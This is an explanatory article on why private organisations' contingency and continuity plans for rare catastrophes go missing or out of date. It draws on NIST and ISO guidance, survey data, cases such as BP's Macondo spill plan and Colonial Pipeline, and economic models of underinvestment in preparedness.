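# Keeping incident-response and continuity plans for rare catastrophes current in private organisations

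## What is a contingency plan for a rare catastrophe, and what does it contain?

A contingency plan is a set of instructions that an organisation prepares for an event that may never happen. Companies, hospitals, banks and power stations write such plans for fires, floods, cyberattacks, toxic releases and the sudden loss of a building or a supplier. A typical plan assigns tasks to people, lists the equipment they will need and limits how long essential work may stop. A rare catastrophe is an event that an organisation may not face for decades but that could destroy it or seriously harm outsiders, such as an explosion at a refinery or the loss of a bank's account records.

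Most large organisations have several of these plans, and the names vary from firm to firm. Swanson, Bowen and colleagues (2010), in *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*, a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), acknowledge that the field lacks universally accepted definitions and that this sometimes causes confusion about what a plan covers. They use "contingency plan" only for plans that restore computer systems. The wider sense suits a chemical works or a hospital better, since much of what can go wrong there does not involve a computer.

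### Response, continuity, disaster recovery and crisis management

An incident-response plan sets out how to detect, contain and report a harmful event while it is under way. A continuity plan sets out how to keep essential work going, or restore it within a set time, after a disruption. During a cyberattack, the response team works to contain the attack while the continuity team works to maintain or restore services such as payroll, patient care or payments, much as it would in a flood.

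Disaster recovery is narrower than either. NIST uses the term for moving computer systems to another site after a major disruption has closed the first one for a long period, so it does not cover an outage that requires no move. In crisis management, senior leaders decide during the event how much to spend, which risks to accept and what to tell the public. Swanson and colleagues do not describe a plan by that name. They assign spending and risk decisions to a senior official and put public statements in a separate crisis communications plan, which typically designates the only people who may answer questions from outside.

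One event can trigger all of these plans at once, and they can conflict. For example, responders may cut a network link that the continuity team needs for its fallback. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, NIST's current guide to incident response, that organisations synchronise their continuity and response plans. They add that continuity planners, who know how to keep work going under severe conditions, can help design the response.

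### What the ISO and NIST documents require

The international reference for continuity is ISO 22301, from the International Organization for Standardization. It sets requirements for a management system, the standing arrangements through which an organisation makes, maintains and improves its plans, and applies to organisations of any type or size. According to ISO's *Security and resilience*, the draft of the third edition, the standard is for organisations that need to keep delivering products and services "at an acceptable predefined capacity" during a disruption. It is used to assess whether an organisation can meet its own continuity needs and obligations, so conformity alone is weak evidence of whether a firm would recover fast enough for its customers or neighbours.

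The draft had reached the end of its comment period by June 2026 and will replace the 2019 edition, which remains in force until then. DIN, the German standards body, also lists an amendment on climate action. According to a guide to the clauses by the company SterlingNext, the amendment requires organisations to assess whether climate change could affect them.

The two NIST guides give more detail on what a plan should contain. Special Publication 800-34, by Swanson and colleagues, covers the recovery of computer systems. NIST still listed its 2010 revision as final in March 2026. It was written for federal agencies, which must have a contingency plan for every information system, but private firms may follow it voluntarily. Some details are dated, such as the references to pagers and fax machines, but the basic structure of the plan works well in other industries. Special Publication 800-61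 covers incident response, and its third revision, by Nelson and colleagues, replaced the 2012 edition in April 2025. It contains far less practical instruction than the previous edition. Nelson and colleagues explain that the details of incident response now change too often for NIST to keep them up to date in a single static publication, and a company that keeps its own plan in a single static document has the same problem.

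### From first alarm to recovery

The parts of a plan are easiest to understand through an example. An invented payment processor passes card payments from 4,000 shops to their banks. It keeps its ledger, the record of who owes what to whom, in one data centre and rents equipped space in another. At 02:10 on a Sunday, monitoring software reports that someone is encrypting files on a ledger server.

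The night engineer first needs a trigger, a condition fixed in advance that puts the plan into effect. Swanson and colleagues suggest basing it on the extent of the damage, the importance of the system, or an outage likely to last longer than the recovery target. The processor has chosen a simple trigger, any unauthorised change to a ledger server, so the engineer can raise the alarm without first working out how serious the incident is. If she had to make that judgement alone, she might well restart the server and wait for a second alert while the intruder moved on to the backups.

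Stopping all payments would protect the ledger, at great expense, and somebody must have the authority to order it. Swanson and colleagues would let only one person activate the plan, with a clearly identified successor. Nelson and colleagues report that most incident-response policies also state which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment. At the processor, the head of operations has this authority, but she is on a night flight, so her deputy gives the order at 02:30. If the plan had named no deputy, the engineer would have had to choose between exceeding her authority and losing the ledger, and she would probably have started another round of phone calls.

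She reached the deputy because the contact list had his mobile number. NIST's sample entry gives home, work and mobile numbers as well as email addresses. A call tree divides the calls by having each person phone a few others, who phone the next. Swanson and colleagues are wary of email because the sender cannot be sure anyone will read the message. The list also has to include outsiders, such as the landlord of the second data centre and the supplier of the backup service. Swanson and colleagues also advise keeping a copy of the plan at the alternate site. The processor would have no contact list if its only copy were on the servers under attack.

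Authority and phone numbers achieve little unless someone also has the technical means to contain the event, that is, to stop it from spreading. The engineer disables the supplier account that the intruder is using and closes the links between the ledger and the rest of the network. She can isolate the ledger because her colleagues built the network with links that close separately. In a chemical plant, the equivalent might be a valve that operators can shut from a distance. Planners do better to consider beforehand whether to delay containment and watch an intruder for a while. Watching yields evidence, but Nelson and colleagues warn that the delay can be dangerous, since the attacker may break into further systems, and they want the legal department to discuss the idea first.

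By 03:00 the processor has legal or contractual duties to notify others, who may include regulators, banks and customers. A usable plan lists each recipient, the deadline and the person who sends the message. The rules differ by sector and place, and new ones appear frequently. Telling shops that the service is down also limits the damage, because they can then take cash or switch to another provider instead of resubmitting the same payments and charging some customers twice.

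The recovery team now works towards targets that management set long before. NIST distinguishes three:

- The maximum tolerable downtime is the longest interruption of a business process that management will accept.
- The recovery time objective is the longest time a particular system may stay out of service before the effect on other systems and on the business becomes unacceptable.
- The recovery point objective is the moment before the disruption to which the organisation must be able to restore its data. It expresses how much recent data the organisation can afford to lose.

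The processor's managers have decided that shops can wait 24 hours for their payments to clear. Working through the queue of delayed payments takes six hours once the ledger is running again. The recovery time objective for the ledger can therefore be no more than 24 − 6 = 18 hours. If the team took 24 hours to restore the ledger, it would finish clearing the queue six hours late. The recovery point objective is 15 minutes, so the company copies the ledger to its second site every 15 minutes.

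Shorter recovery-time targets cost more to meet. A fully mirrored site offers nearly continuous service and is the most expensive choice. An empty building with power and telecommunications is the cheapest to maintain, but staff may need a long time to equip it. Swanson and colleagues look for the recovery time at which the cost of the interruption equals the cost of recovery. They count only costs to the organisation, so planners at a chemical works would have to add the harm to people living nearby. Without any targets, each team tends to restore whatever is easiest or whatever the most insistent manager asks for.

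Staff restore the ledger at the second site in a fixed order, with the operating system before the application and its data. They check the backup for signs of tampering before loading it. The ledger is running again at 19:30, after 17 hours, and the queue clears at 01:30 on Monday, an hour before the limit.

The return to normal is a separate phase. Staff check that the data are complete and that every function works, sometimes while the old and new sites run in parallel, before the company formally ends the emergency. They also make a fresh full backup, restock what they used, and write an after-action review of what went wrong and what must change. Companies in a hurry are tempted to skip these steps. If the processor did so, it could easily reopen the supplier account the intruder had used and have no clean backup when the next attack came.

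The last part of the plan is a schedule of exercises and reviews. NIST's sample policy calls for a review and a test every year. Swanson and colleagues also recommend reviewing the plan after any significant change, and reviewing contact lists more often than the rest. The exercises range from a discussion around a table to a full move to the alternate site, with more demanding exercises for more important systems.

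### Written, current and workable

People who report that their organisation "has a plan" may mean that the plan is written, current or workable. A written plan is a completed document. A current plan matches the organisation as it is today, including its staff, equipment, suppliers and legal duties. A workable plan is one the organisation could carry out with the people and equipment it has, in the time it has set.

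A plan can easily meet some of these conditions and not others. Suppose the processor's document is complete and every name in it is right, but the last trial restoration of the ledger took 30 hours. The plan is written and current, but it is not workable against an 18-hour target. It is a paper plan, a document that the organisation could not carry out. Conversely, an experienced team can often work around an old phone number, and a few veterans may manage with no document at all for as long as they stay with the company. Swanson and colleagues want staff to be able to perform their recovery roles without the document, because the disruption may make it inaccessible for the first few hours. They also want the document to contain procedures clear enough for people who have never seen the system.

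An inspector can confirm that a plan exists by asking for a copy. To find out whether it is current, she has to compare it with the staff directory, the equipment inventory and the supplier contracts. The only way to find out whether it works is to try to carry it out, in an exercise or a real event. Many checks stop at the first step because it takes by far the least work.

### Why rarity matters

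When events are frequent, people do much of this checking in the course of ordinary work. If a server fails every month, somebody calls the numbers on the contact list every month and notices any that are wrong. This is now partly true of cybersecurity. Nelson and colleagues recall that at the time of NIST's 2012 guide, incidents were relatively rare and responders usually finished within a day or two. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months. Response teams get plenty of practice, and Nelson and colleagues urge them to share what they learn before the recovery ends.

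That practice covers only part of what a team must do in a catastrophe. A team that isolates an infected laptop every week has practised raising the alarm, making the first calls and containing a small problem. It has not shut down the whole business or moved to the second site, and it has probably never had to deal with its regulator at night. Those parts of the plan may go unused for decades while staff leave and equipment changes, and daily work doesn't reveal the resulting errors. Frequent success with small incidents can even mislead managers about how ready they are for a large one. Nelson and colleagues accept that nobody can write procedures for every situation. They suggest documenting the most common incidents, and also the important processes that an organisation may urgently need in an emergency, such as rebuilding the system that controls everyone's logins.

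Assumptions that hold in small events can also fail in large ones. Swanson and colleagues point out that several companies may rent the same recovery site, which may not have room for them all if one disaster hits many of them at once. Transport may stop, and replacement equipment may arrive late because other victims have ordered it too. The people named in the plan may be injured, in which case the organisation will need contractors or staff from another region to do their work.

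## How often are such plans missing, incomplete or out of date?

Nobody counts contingency plans across all industries and hazards. The best figures are for cyberattacks, because governments regularly survey firms about them. Most large firms now have a written plan for a cyberattack, but many have not tested it. For explosions, oil spills and other rare catastrophes, hardly any figures exist, and most of what outsiders know comes from investigations after a plan has failed.

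### Official counts

The newest large survey is the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Between August and December 2025, the research company Ipsos questioned a random sample of 2,112 businesses, excluding sole traders and firms with no computers or online presence. Of these businesses, 25% reported having "a formal incident response plan" for dealing with a cyber breach. The share was 21% among micro businesses (fewer than ten employees), 57% among medium-sized firms (50 to 249 employees) and 76% among large ones.

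Most British firms are tiny, so the overall figure mainly describes shops and small offices. The figure for large firms is more relevant to organisations whose failure could harm many outsiders. It is based on only 155 firms and could easily be seven points too high or too low, but it still suggests that about one large firm in four has no formal plan. Among finance and insurance firms, 53% had one, a higher share than for businesses as a whole. The overall share had barely changed from 23% the previous year.

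Firms were much more likely to say what they would do after a breach than to have prepared for one. While 81% told Ipsos that they inform their directors after a breach, or would do so, only 34% had written guidance on whom to notify. Of the measures Ipsos listed, which also included assigned roles and a plan for public statements, 45% of firms had none.

Ipsos also held 44 longer interviews and found that most of these organisations had some sort of incident-response plan. The difference is probably because people in conversation will count a page in the staff handbook that they might hesitate to call a formal plan. DSIT describes these plans as largely untested or incomplete. A manager at a large manufacturer said the company's plan was neither fully documented nor tested, and added, "This keeps me awake at night."

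Ipsos interviewed 521 medium and large businesses between June and August 2025 for DSIT's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026). Of these, 67% of medium-sized firms and 84% of large ones had an incident-response plan, eight to ten percentage points more than in the breaches survey of the same year. DSIT warns that the two surveys ask different questions and that their results are not comparable, which is a good reason not to rely on any single percentage.

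In the longitudinal survey, half of the businesses with incident-management processes had tested them (65% of large firms and 45% of medium-sized ones). If these are roughly the same businesses as the 69% with a plan, about 35% of medium and large businesses have a tested plan (0.69 × 0.50 ≈ 0.35).

Ipsos re-interviews the same organisations where it can, so DSIT can also track whether they gain or lose a plan. On the most natural reading of its figures, 33% of the organisations without a plan at their first interview had one by the second, while 17% of those with a plan no longer reported one. Few firms would abolish such a plan on purpose. Some probably let it lapse, and in others a new respondent may not have known that the plan existed. A plan unknown to the firm's own security manager would be of little use in an attack.

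Australia's financial regulators have found similar gaps. For *Spotlight on cyber* (2023), the Australian Securities and Investments Commission emailed about 30,000 companies and licence holders and received 697 self-assessments. Among participants, 33% had no cyber incident-response plan and 35% did not test theirs, though these groups may overlap. More than half (58%) did not test their response with critical suppliers. Participants had some reason to be candid, because they answered anonymously and 95% of them asked for a private comparison with their peers. But firms that chose to take part probably take cybersecurity more seriously than those that did not, so the position across all 30,000 may well be worse.

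The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, requires each firm to have an independent auditor check its information security, according to *Cybersecurity the lessons from APRA's stocktake* by the software company Protecht. The first round covered about 24% of the firms that APRA regulates. APRA's *Cyber security stocktake exposes gaps* lists failure to review or test response plans regularly among the six most common weaknesses (the law firm Mallesons dates the publication to July 2023 in *APRA finds gaps in compliance with CPS 234*). Independent audits are better evidence than a questionnaire, but the list does not show how many firms share each weakness.

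In an earlier APRA data collection, 22% of firms had not tested their cyber response plans in the previous 12 months, and more than a third had not tested the backups of their critical systems (Green, Farthing and Scott, 2021). Some firms had therefore tested their plans without checking that they could restore the data those plans depended on.

APRA has since found gaps in planning for dependence on AI. IDM's *APRA Threatens Action Over AI Governance Failures* reports that APRA reviewed large financial institutions in late 2025 and wrote to all the firms it regulates on 30 April 2026. Some institutions relied heavily on a single AI provider for several purposes, and RegTech Analyst's *APRA calls for better AI risk management in finance* mentions gaps in contingency planning among the findings. A bank's plans may cover the loss of its data centre thoroughly but omit the loss of an AI supplier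 it took on last year.

### Surveys by vendors and professional bodies

Companies that sell security services report much higher figures. BetaNews' *Enterprises struggle with serious gaps in cyber response plans* reports that 96% of 1,000 businesses surveyed for the security vendor Semperis had a cyber crisis plan, but 45% named out-of-date plans as an obstacle to an effective response. Digital IT News' *2026 CISO Survey* covers a 2026 survey of more than 600 senior cybersecurity decision makers by Sygnia, which sells incident-response services. It reports that 99% had formal plans, but 73% thought their organisation would not be fully ready for a significant attack the next day.

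Organisations that employ a senior cybersecurity executive have already spent money on cybersecurity, so we would expect nearly all of them to have plans. This doesn't contradict the 76% that Ipsos found among large British firms. The vendors also have something to sell to anyone who feels unprepared. Their figures are better evidence that people with plans doubt them than of how many plans are bad.

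Deloitte's *Crisis management and the board* (2026) covers a wider range of events. The consultancy and the Society for Corporate Governance, an American professional association, surveyed 76 public and 17 private companies in late 2025. Among public companies, 31% of the mid-sized and 13% of the large had no formal crisis plan. Deloitte puts the share that both reviewed and tested their plan at least every two years at 57% of large companies and 25% of mid-sized ones. It also compared the crises that companies had met in the past three years with the ones their plans covered:

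| Companies and type of crisis | Had faced it | Plan covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Large public: supply chain or geopolitical disruption | 41% | 32% |
| Large public: major litigation | 28% | 9% |
| Large public: regulatory investigation | 25% | 9% |
| Private: regulatory investigation | 41% | 8% |
| Private: major litigation | 35% | 8% |

The sample is small (8% of the private companies must be a single company), and a general plan may work for a lawsuit without mentioning lawsuits. Still, the companies had recently been through these crises, so one would expect their plans to cover at least those.

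Surveys of continuity managers are less helpful for counting missing plans, because a firm with no continuity programme rarely has anyone to answer them. All 74 respondents to Disaster Recovery Journal's *The State of Disaster Recovery Preparedness 2026* (2026) had a disaster-recovery programme. The Business Continuity Institute, a professional body, reports in *From Tick-Box to Practice* (2025) that managers are concentrating more on exercises and recovery. This finding describes the work of active programmes, not how many firms have none.

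### Why firms overstate their readiness

The person who answers a survey about plans is often the person responsible for them. In small firms, DSIT notes, this tends to be a senior manager describing their own priorities. Such people can give too favourable an answer without being dishonest, because they know that the document exists and, in most firms, nothing has happened to show them whether it works. For that reason, DSIT treats organisations with no reported incidents as having an unknown ability to respond and recover, since a quiet year may reflect good defences or luck.

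*When Business Continuity Fails* (2026), published by RIMS, an American society for risk managers, presents a survey of more than 500 senior leaders. Of these, 92% were confident of meeting their recovery objectives, but only 39% had met their recovery time objective in their most significant disruption. The exact figures deserve some suspicion, since RIMS also states that 75% missed their recovery targets entirely, and the 39% and 75% figures can't both describe the same disruption. Overconfidence of this kind is still plausible, because staff usually set a recovery target on paper and measure the real recovery time only when something breaks.

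The yes-or-no question adds to the problem because a respondent with a finished plan can truthfully answer yes even if half the people named in it have left. Some respondents make the opposite error because they don't know about a plan that another department keeps, but such errors are unlikely to offset the overstatement.

### From cyberattacks to rarer events

Cyber incidents are common and mostly mild. In DSIT's breaches survey, 43% of businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the previous 12 months, and about half of these had experienced only phishing, fraudulent messages meant to trick staff into giving away passwords or money. The median cost of the worst incident was £0. Even among medium and large firms, only one incident in twenty cost £10,000 or more. DSIT acknowledges that a survey of this size measures rare, very expensive attacks poorly. Its figures on plans therefore mostly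 reflect preparation for frequent, small attacks rather than for catastrophes.

Firms seem to learn from harmful incidents. In the longitudinal survey, organisations that had suffered one were 2.8 times as likely to gain a response plan as to lose one, compared with 1.1 times for organisations that had not. A refinery cannot improve its plan for a major explosion in the same way, because it may never have an explosion, and the first could destroy the refinery. This suggests that plans for rare catastrophes are in worse condition than plans for cyberattacks.

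The law generally requires operators of oil rigs, nuclear plants and large chemical works to have an approved emergency plan before they may operate, so they lack a plan much less often than small businesses do. However, a firm can meet such a requirement with a plan that exists only on paper.

### Plans that reassure

A careful reader can sometimes spot an inadequate plan without testing it. The Australian regulator ASIC took FIIG Securities, a bond broker that it said held about A$3 billion of client assets, to court over its cybersecurity, and in 2026 the Federal Court ordered the firm to pay A$2.5 million. FIIG had an incident-response plan, but according to JD Supra's *First ASIC Penalty For Cybersecurity Failures*, the firm and ASIC agreed that the plan did not set out clearly how to confirm an incident, who would contain and investigate it, or how staff should escalate it. They also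 agreed that FIIG had not tested the plan every year.

Flaws in a long, detailed plan can be harder to notice. The American sociologist Lee Clarke studied such plans in *Mission Improbable* (1999) and called them "fantasy documents". A fire brigade that has fought thousands of fires knows roughly how many crews a burning warehouse needs, but Clarke argues that nobody has comparable knowledge of how to clean up a giant oil spill in open water, evacuate Long Island after a reactor accident or restore a country after a nuclear war, three of the cases he examines. The organisations involved still have to convince regulators, courts and neighbours that the danger is under control, or they may not be allowed to sail the tanker or start the reactor, so in his account they write a plan that looks just like one for a warehouse fire.

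According to Clarke, planners make up for what they don't know about an unfamiliar event by likening it to a familiar one. American civil-defence officials, for instance, could treat the evacuation of cities before a nuclear attack as a larger version of an evacuation before a hurricane. The comparison gives them numbers and procedures, and the resulting plan persuades people even though nobody has evidence that it would work. In Clarke's account, many planners believe what they write, which makes the documents more convincing.

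### BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico

On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The explosion killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. BP had a regional spill-response plan of more than 500 pages, last revised in 2009, which the federal regulator had approved.

The presidential commission that investigated the disaster reviewed the plan in its report, *Deep Water* (2011). BP had named Peter Lutz, a sea turtle specialist, as a wildlife expert, although he had died several years before BP submitted the plan. It had listed walruses, sea otters and sea lions among the animals at risk, none of which lives in the Gulf. The commissioners found that half of one appendix was copied from government websites, with no visible effort to check whether the text applied to the region. BP had also used identical words to analyse the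 shoreline effects of three different worst cases.

These mistakes embarrassed BP, but its overestimate of how much oil it could recover was more serious. BP said its available vessels and equipment could recover about 490,000 barrels a day, and the largest leak in its worst-case scenarios was 250,000 barrels a day. Government scientists later estimated that the well had leaked at most about 62,000 barrels a day, a quarter of that worst case. Yet skimmers, the vessels that collect oil from the surface, recovered only about 3% of the roughly 4.9 million barrels that the scientists thought had escaped. That is about 150,000 barrels in three months, less than a third of what BP had said it could recover in a day. Part of the reason is that the industry's ratings started from how much a skimmer could pump, while at sea the limit was how much oil it could reach before the oil spread out, sank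 or evaporated. BP also had no proven way to close a leaking well a mile below the surface and had to develop one while the oil flowed.

On 15 June 2010, a US House subcommittee questioned the heads of BP, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell. Its staff had compared the companies' plans for oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico, and its chairman, Edward Markey, called them virtually identical. The same contractor had helped prepare all five. BP's plan and three of the others promised to protect walruses, which do not live in the Gulf. Two of the other plans also listed the same turtle expert's telephone number as BP's, although he had died. Rex Tillerson, the head of ExxonMobil, conceded that including walruses was embarrassing.

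The companies shared response contractors and much of the same equipment, so parts of their plans should have been similar. The mentions of walruses are better evidence of poor review, because a biologist who knew the Gulf would have removed them after a single reading. Four large companies and a regulator had apparently let the plans pass without such a reading.

### Colonial Pipeline, Marks and Spencer and Jaguar Land Rover

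Three more recent cases are harder to judge. In May 2021 criminals encrypted office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which supplied nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told a Senate committee the next month that the company's emergency response plan did not specifically cover ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays. Part of the response went well. By Blount's account, staff found the ransom note shortly before 5 a.m. and had shut down the whole 5,500-mile pipeline by 6:10, because they already had the authority to stop it.

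Starting again was harder, and the company took five days to begin. In 2022 the federal pipeline regulator proposed a penalty of nearly $1 million, partly because Colonial had allegedly failed to prepare for shutting down and restarting the system manually. The regulator had inspected Colonial in 2020, before the attack. If the allegation is right, the absence of the word "ransomware" from Colonial's plan matters much less, because the company had neglected an ordinary part of running a pipeline that it would also have needed after a fire or a long power cut.

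The British retailer Marks and Spencer stopped taking online orders for about six weeks after a cyberattack in April 2025. It expected to lose around £300 million in profit before insurance and other savings. In July its general counsel, Nick Folland, told a parliamentary committee that other companies should make sure they could operate with pen and paper for a time, which suggests that Marks and Spencer had difficulty working without its computers. An anonymous employee had told Sky News in May that the company had no plan for a cyberattack, but no published document confirms this.

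Jaguar Land Rover, the carmaker, shut down its systems after a cyberattack at the end of August 2025 and did not begin to restart production until October. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, which assesses the cost of large cyber incidents for the insurance industry, estimated that the attack cost the British economy about £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Many were suppliers with no other large customer. The government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to protect the supply chain. Jaguar Land Rover has not published its plan, and a five-week stoppage is weak evidence of how good the plan was. A company may stay closed that long because it has no usable backups, or because it is carefully following a plan to rebuild every system before reconnecting it.

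### How an outsider can tell the difference

Clarke's thesis is hard to test because outsiders cannot see why somebody wrote a plan. After a disaster, almost any failed plan can look like a fantasy, even one written by competent people who faced something they could not have foreseen. Asking what evidence the planners had for their promises at the time is more useful than asking whether they were sincere, since Clarke accepts that many of them are.

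Dates can sometimes show whether a plan has gone out of date or was already wrong when it was written. A plan that contains the telephone number of a manager who left last month has gone out of date. BP's plan was already wrong when the company revised it in 2009, because Lutz had been dead for about four years and there were no walruses in the Gulf. An outsider who can see earlier versions of a plan can check its details of staff, equipment and suppliers in the same way.

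Another useful check is whether the disaster fell within the limits the planners had set. Macondo was well within them, so BP cannot argue that the leak was larger than anyone had prepared for. Ransomware apparently fell outside Colonial's plan, but such attacks had been disrupting companies for years by 2021, so the omission looks more like neglect than bad luck.

Spending is harder to fake than a written plan. A company that means to use its plan will have signed contracts with the suppliers named in it, bought the equipment, and kept records of trials that went badly and what it changed afterwards. Outsiders should be suspicious of large promises without such records, such as a recovery rate that nobody has achieved at sea. Nobody outside Marks and Spencer and Jaguar Land Rover has the documents needed to judge those companies by this test.

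Even in BP's case, the evidence fits a more ordinary explanation than Clarke's. A contractor reused an old template, a busy manager signed it and an official approved it without reading it closely. Clarke could reply that people are only this careless with a document they don't expect to use. The two explanations call for different remedies, though. Closer checking would catch a plan written carelessly, but it would do less about one written to reassure, because the company gets its permit by appearing to be in control. Tillerson told the same hearing that the industry concentrated on preventing large spills because it was not well equipped to deal with them. That described its readiness more accurately than the plans the regulator had approved, but a company that had said so in its plan might not have been allowed to drill.

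## Why does preparation lose out to other work?

Even a company that means to use its plan has reasons to put off keeping it usable. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year. A manager who stays four years has a 96% chance of never experiencing one (0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96), but the chance of at least one at the site over thirty years is 26% (1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26). Kunreuther and Useem, two Wharton professors who interviewed managers, directors and executives at more than 100 of the largest US companies, advise firms to calculate the risk over 25 years, because a chance of more than one in five is harder to dismiss than one in a hundred. That longer period is right for the site, but the manager can correctly object that she will be gone for most of it.

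Many managers stay in post for less than four years. Garicano and Rayo (2015) report in *Why organizations fail*, a survey of research on badly designed organisations, that managers at BP's refineries stayed for less than two years on average. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, a manager who stays two years has a 98% chance of leaving before it happens. If a workable plan takes a year to build and test, most of the work and expense fall to her, but her successors get most of the benefit.

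### What a plan is worth, and to whom

A hypothetical chemical works has a 1% chance each year of a large toxic release. Without a workable plan, a release would do £1 billion of harm to people living nearby. With one, staff would warn the neighbours sooner and close the right valves, which would reduce the harm to £250 million. The company is worth £300 million, has no insurance and must compensate the neighbours as far as it can. Keeping the plan workable costs £1 million a year. The site manager receives 2% of the profit as a bonus, so this spending reduces her bonus by £20,000 a year. A badly handled release would cost her £2 million in future pay, and a well-handled one £1 million.

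| Who | Loss without the plan | Loss with the plan | Average benefit per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | £2 million | £1 million | £10,000 | £20,000 |
| Owners | £300 million | £250 million | £500,000 | about £1 million |
| Neighbours, after compensation | £700 million | £0 | £7 million | £0 |

The plan yields about £7.5 million a year for £1 million, but the manager and the owners, who decide whether to pay for it, would each spend about twice what they gain. The neighbours would benefit most, but they have no say in the budget and probably don't know that the plan needs work. This result depends on the figures used. If the company were worth £1 billion, for example, its owners would save £7.5 million a year and have good reason to pay.

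### When the harm exceeds what the company owns

A person or firm that cannot pay what a court orders is called "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that this can weaken the incentive to take care. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as though it were $30,000, since nobody can collect the rest. Shavell also imagines an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The company may build the plant when it should not, and then spend too little on safety.

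In Shavell's model, a firm spends x on care, and an accident causing a loss of L happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The best x for society minimises x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected loss. A firm with assets y, smaller than L, can lose only y, so if it is risk-neutral it minimises x + p(x)y. For the chemical works, y is £300 million and L is £1 billion, so cutting the probability of a release by one percentage point is worth £3 million to the owners and £10 million to society. Shavell finds that when a firm is liable for every accident it causes, it takes no care if it has very few assets, and above that level it takes more care the more assets it has.

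Shavell treats the size of the loss as fixed, but a contingency plan mostly reduces the loss once an accident has begun. Owners can have no incentive to limit the loss in this way. Suppose the plan at the chemical works cut the harm only from £1 billion to £400 million. The neighbours would gain £6 million a year on average, but the owners would gain nothing because the release would bankrupt the company either way.

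The incentive is stronger under a negligence rule, which makes a firm liable only if it took less than due care. A firm that takes due care owes nothing, so taking care may be worthwhile even for a firm that could not pay for the whole accident. This works only if the court can recognise due care. A judge can read a plan much more easily than she can find out whether the night shift could have carried it out. If the document alone satisfies her, a firm can avoid liability with a plan that its staff could not have followed.

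Insurance could make owners count the whole loss, but a firm with few assets has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover would spend seven-tenths of the premium on losses they would never have borne. An insurer that can check a precaution cheaply can charge less to firms that take it. Cover weakens the motive to take precautions that the insurer cannot check cheaply, such as training a nuclear plant's operators, which is Shavell's example. Much of a contingency plan depends on training of this kind, so an insurer would have to watch an exercise to price the cover properly. A later paper, Shavell (2005), examines laws that require insurance or a minimum level of assets.

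Limited liability best explains why plans are neglected at small firms with dangerous products and at subsidiaries set up with few assets. It explains much less about BP, which survived the Macondo spill and paid for it. BP's shareholders therefore had a great deal to lose from a bad plan, and something inside the company must have kept their interest from influencing the people who wrote and approved the plan.

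### Work that nobody measures

One possible reason is the way firms reward their staff. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employee with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. They give the example of a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Teachers would probably work harder at what the tests cover, but critics feared they would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and spoken expression, which the tests don't cover.

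In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employee earns a fixed wage plus a bonus for each measured result, and finds effort burdensome. In the main case, the burden depends only on her total effort, so a higher bonus for one task draws effort away from the others. If the employer cannot measure one of the tasks, it may do best to pay only a fixed wage, even when it can measure the rest perfectly well. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why firms pay so many people flat salaries.

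Readiness for a rare event is extremely hard to measure. A factory manager's output appears in a weekly report, but the firm may never learn during her career how good her emergency plan is. It can check whether she updated the document by the end of March. If it rewards her for that, she will probably change only the date on the cover each year, because a real update takes far longer and earns her no more.

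Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend making one person responsible for each task, and giving easily measured tasks to one employee and tasks that are hard to measure to another. For a contingency plan, this suggests appointing a continuity manager on a fixed salary. She can write the plan alone but cannot rehearse it without the engineers and operators, whose own managers still answer for output, so the firm could end up with an excellent plan that nobody has practised.

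### Earnings targets and bonuses

Senior managers face the same problem on a larger scale, because investors see the company's earnings every quarter but almost never see its plans for catastrophes. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed finance executives at 401 American firms. They asked what each company might do if, near the end of a quarter, it seemed likely to miss its earnings target. Of those who answered, 80% said the company might cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said it might delay a new project even if that meant a small loss in value.

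The survey also described a project with a 16% return at a company that pays 12% for its capital, so the project was worth doing. It would reduce the current quarter's earnings by ten cents per share. On average, executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% if the company would still meet the analysts' estimate, and at 59% if the ten cents would make it miss.

Only about one in ten of the executives approached took part, and they described what they might do in a hypothetical situation. Graham and colleagues also wondered whether the accounting scandals of the time had made executives more willing to admit to cutting spending than to adjusting the accounts. Even so, executives had little reason to falsely claim they would sacrifice value. Many thought they were choosing the lesser evil, given how harshly markets react to a missed target. In *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to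 Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, published by Duke's Fuqua School of Business, Rajgopal said that finance chiefs dislike the system but must "play the game or risk losing their jobs".

The survey did not ask about contingency plans. But an emergency exercise is like maintenance because a company can postpone it for a quarter and show the saving at once. An exercise is even easier to postpone, since no machine will break down as a result. The stock market may not be the only cause. Among the few executives surveyed from private companies, 86% said they might cut discretionary spending, a slightly higher share than at public companies.

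A bonus can make matters worse by rewarding a manager for accepting a small chance of disaster. Garicano and Rayo set this out in a model where a manager can choose any pattern of results whose average stays within a given limit. Suppose that limit is a profit of £100 million a year, the worst possible loss is £890 million, and she earns her bonus only in years when profit reaches £110 million. Her best choice is to make exactly £110 million in 99 years out of 100 and lose £890 million in the other (0.99 × 110 − 0.01 × 890 = 100). She collects the bonus 99% of the time and seems reliable. If the worst possible loss were £9.89 billion, she could miss the bonus only once in a thousand years.

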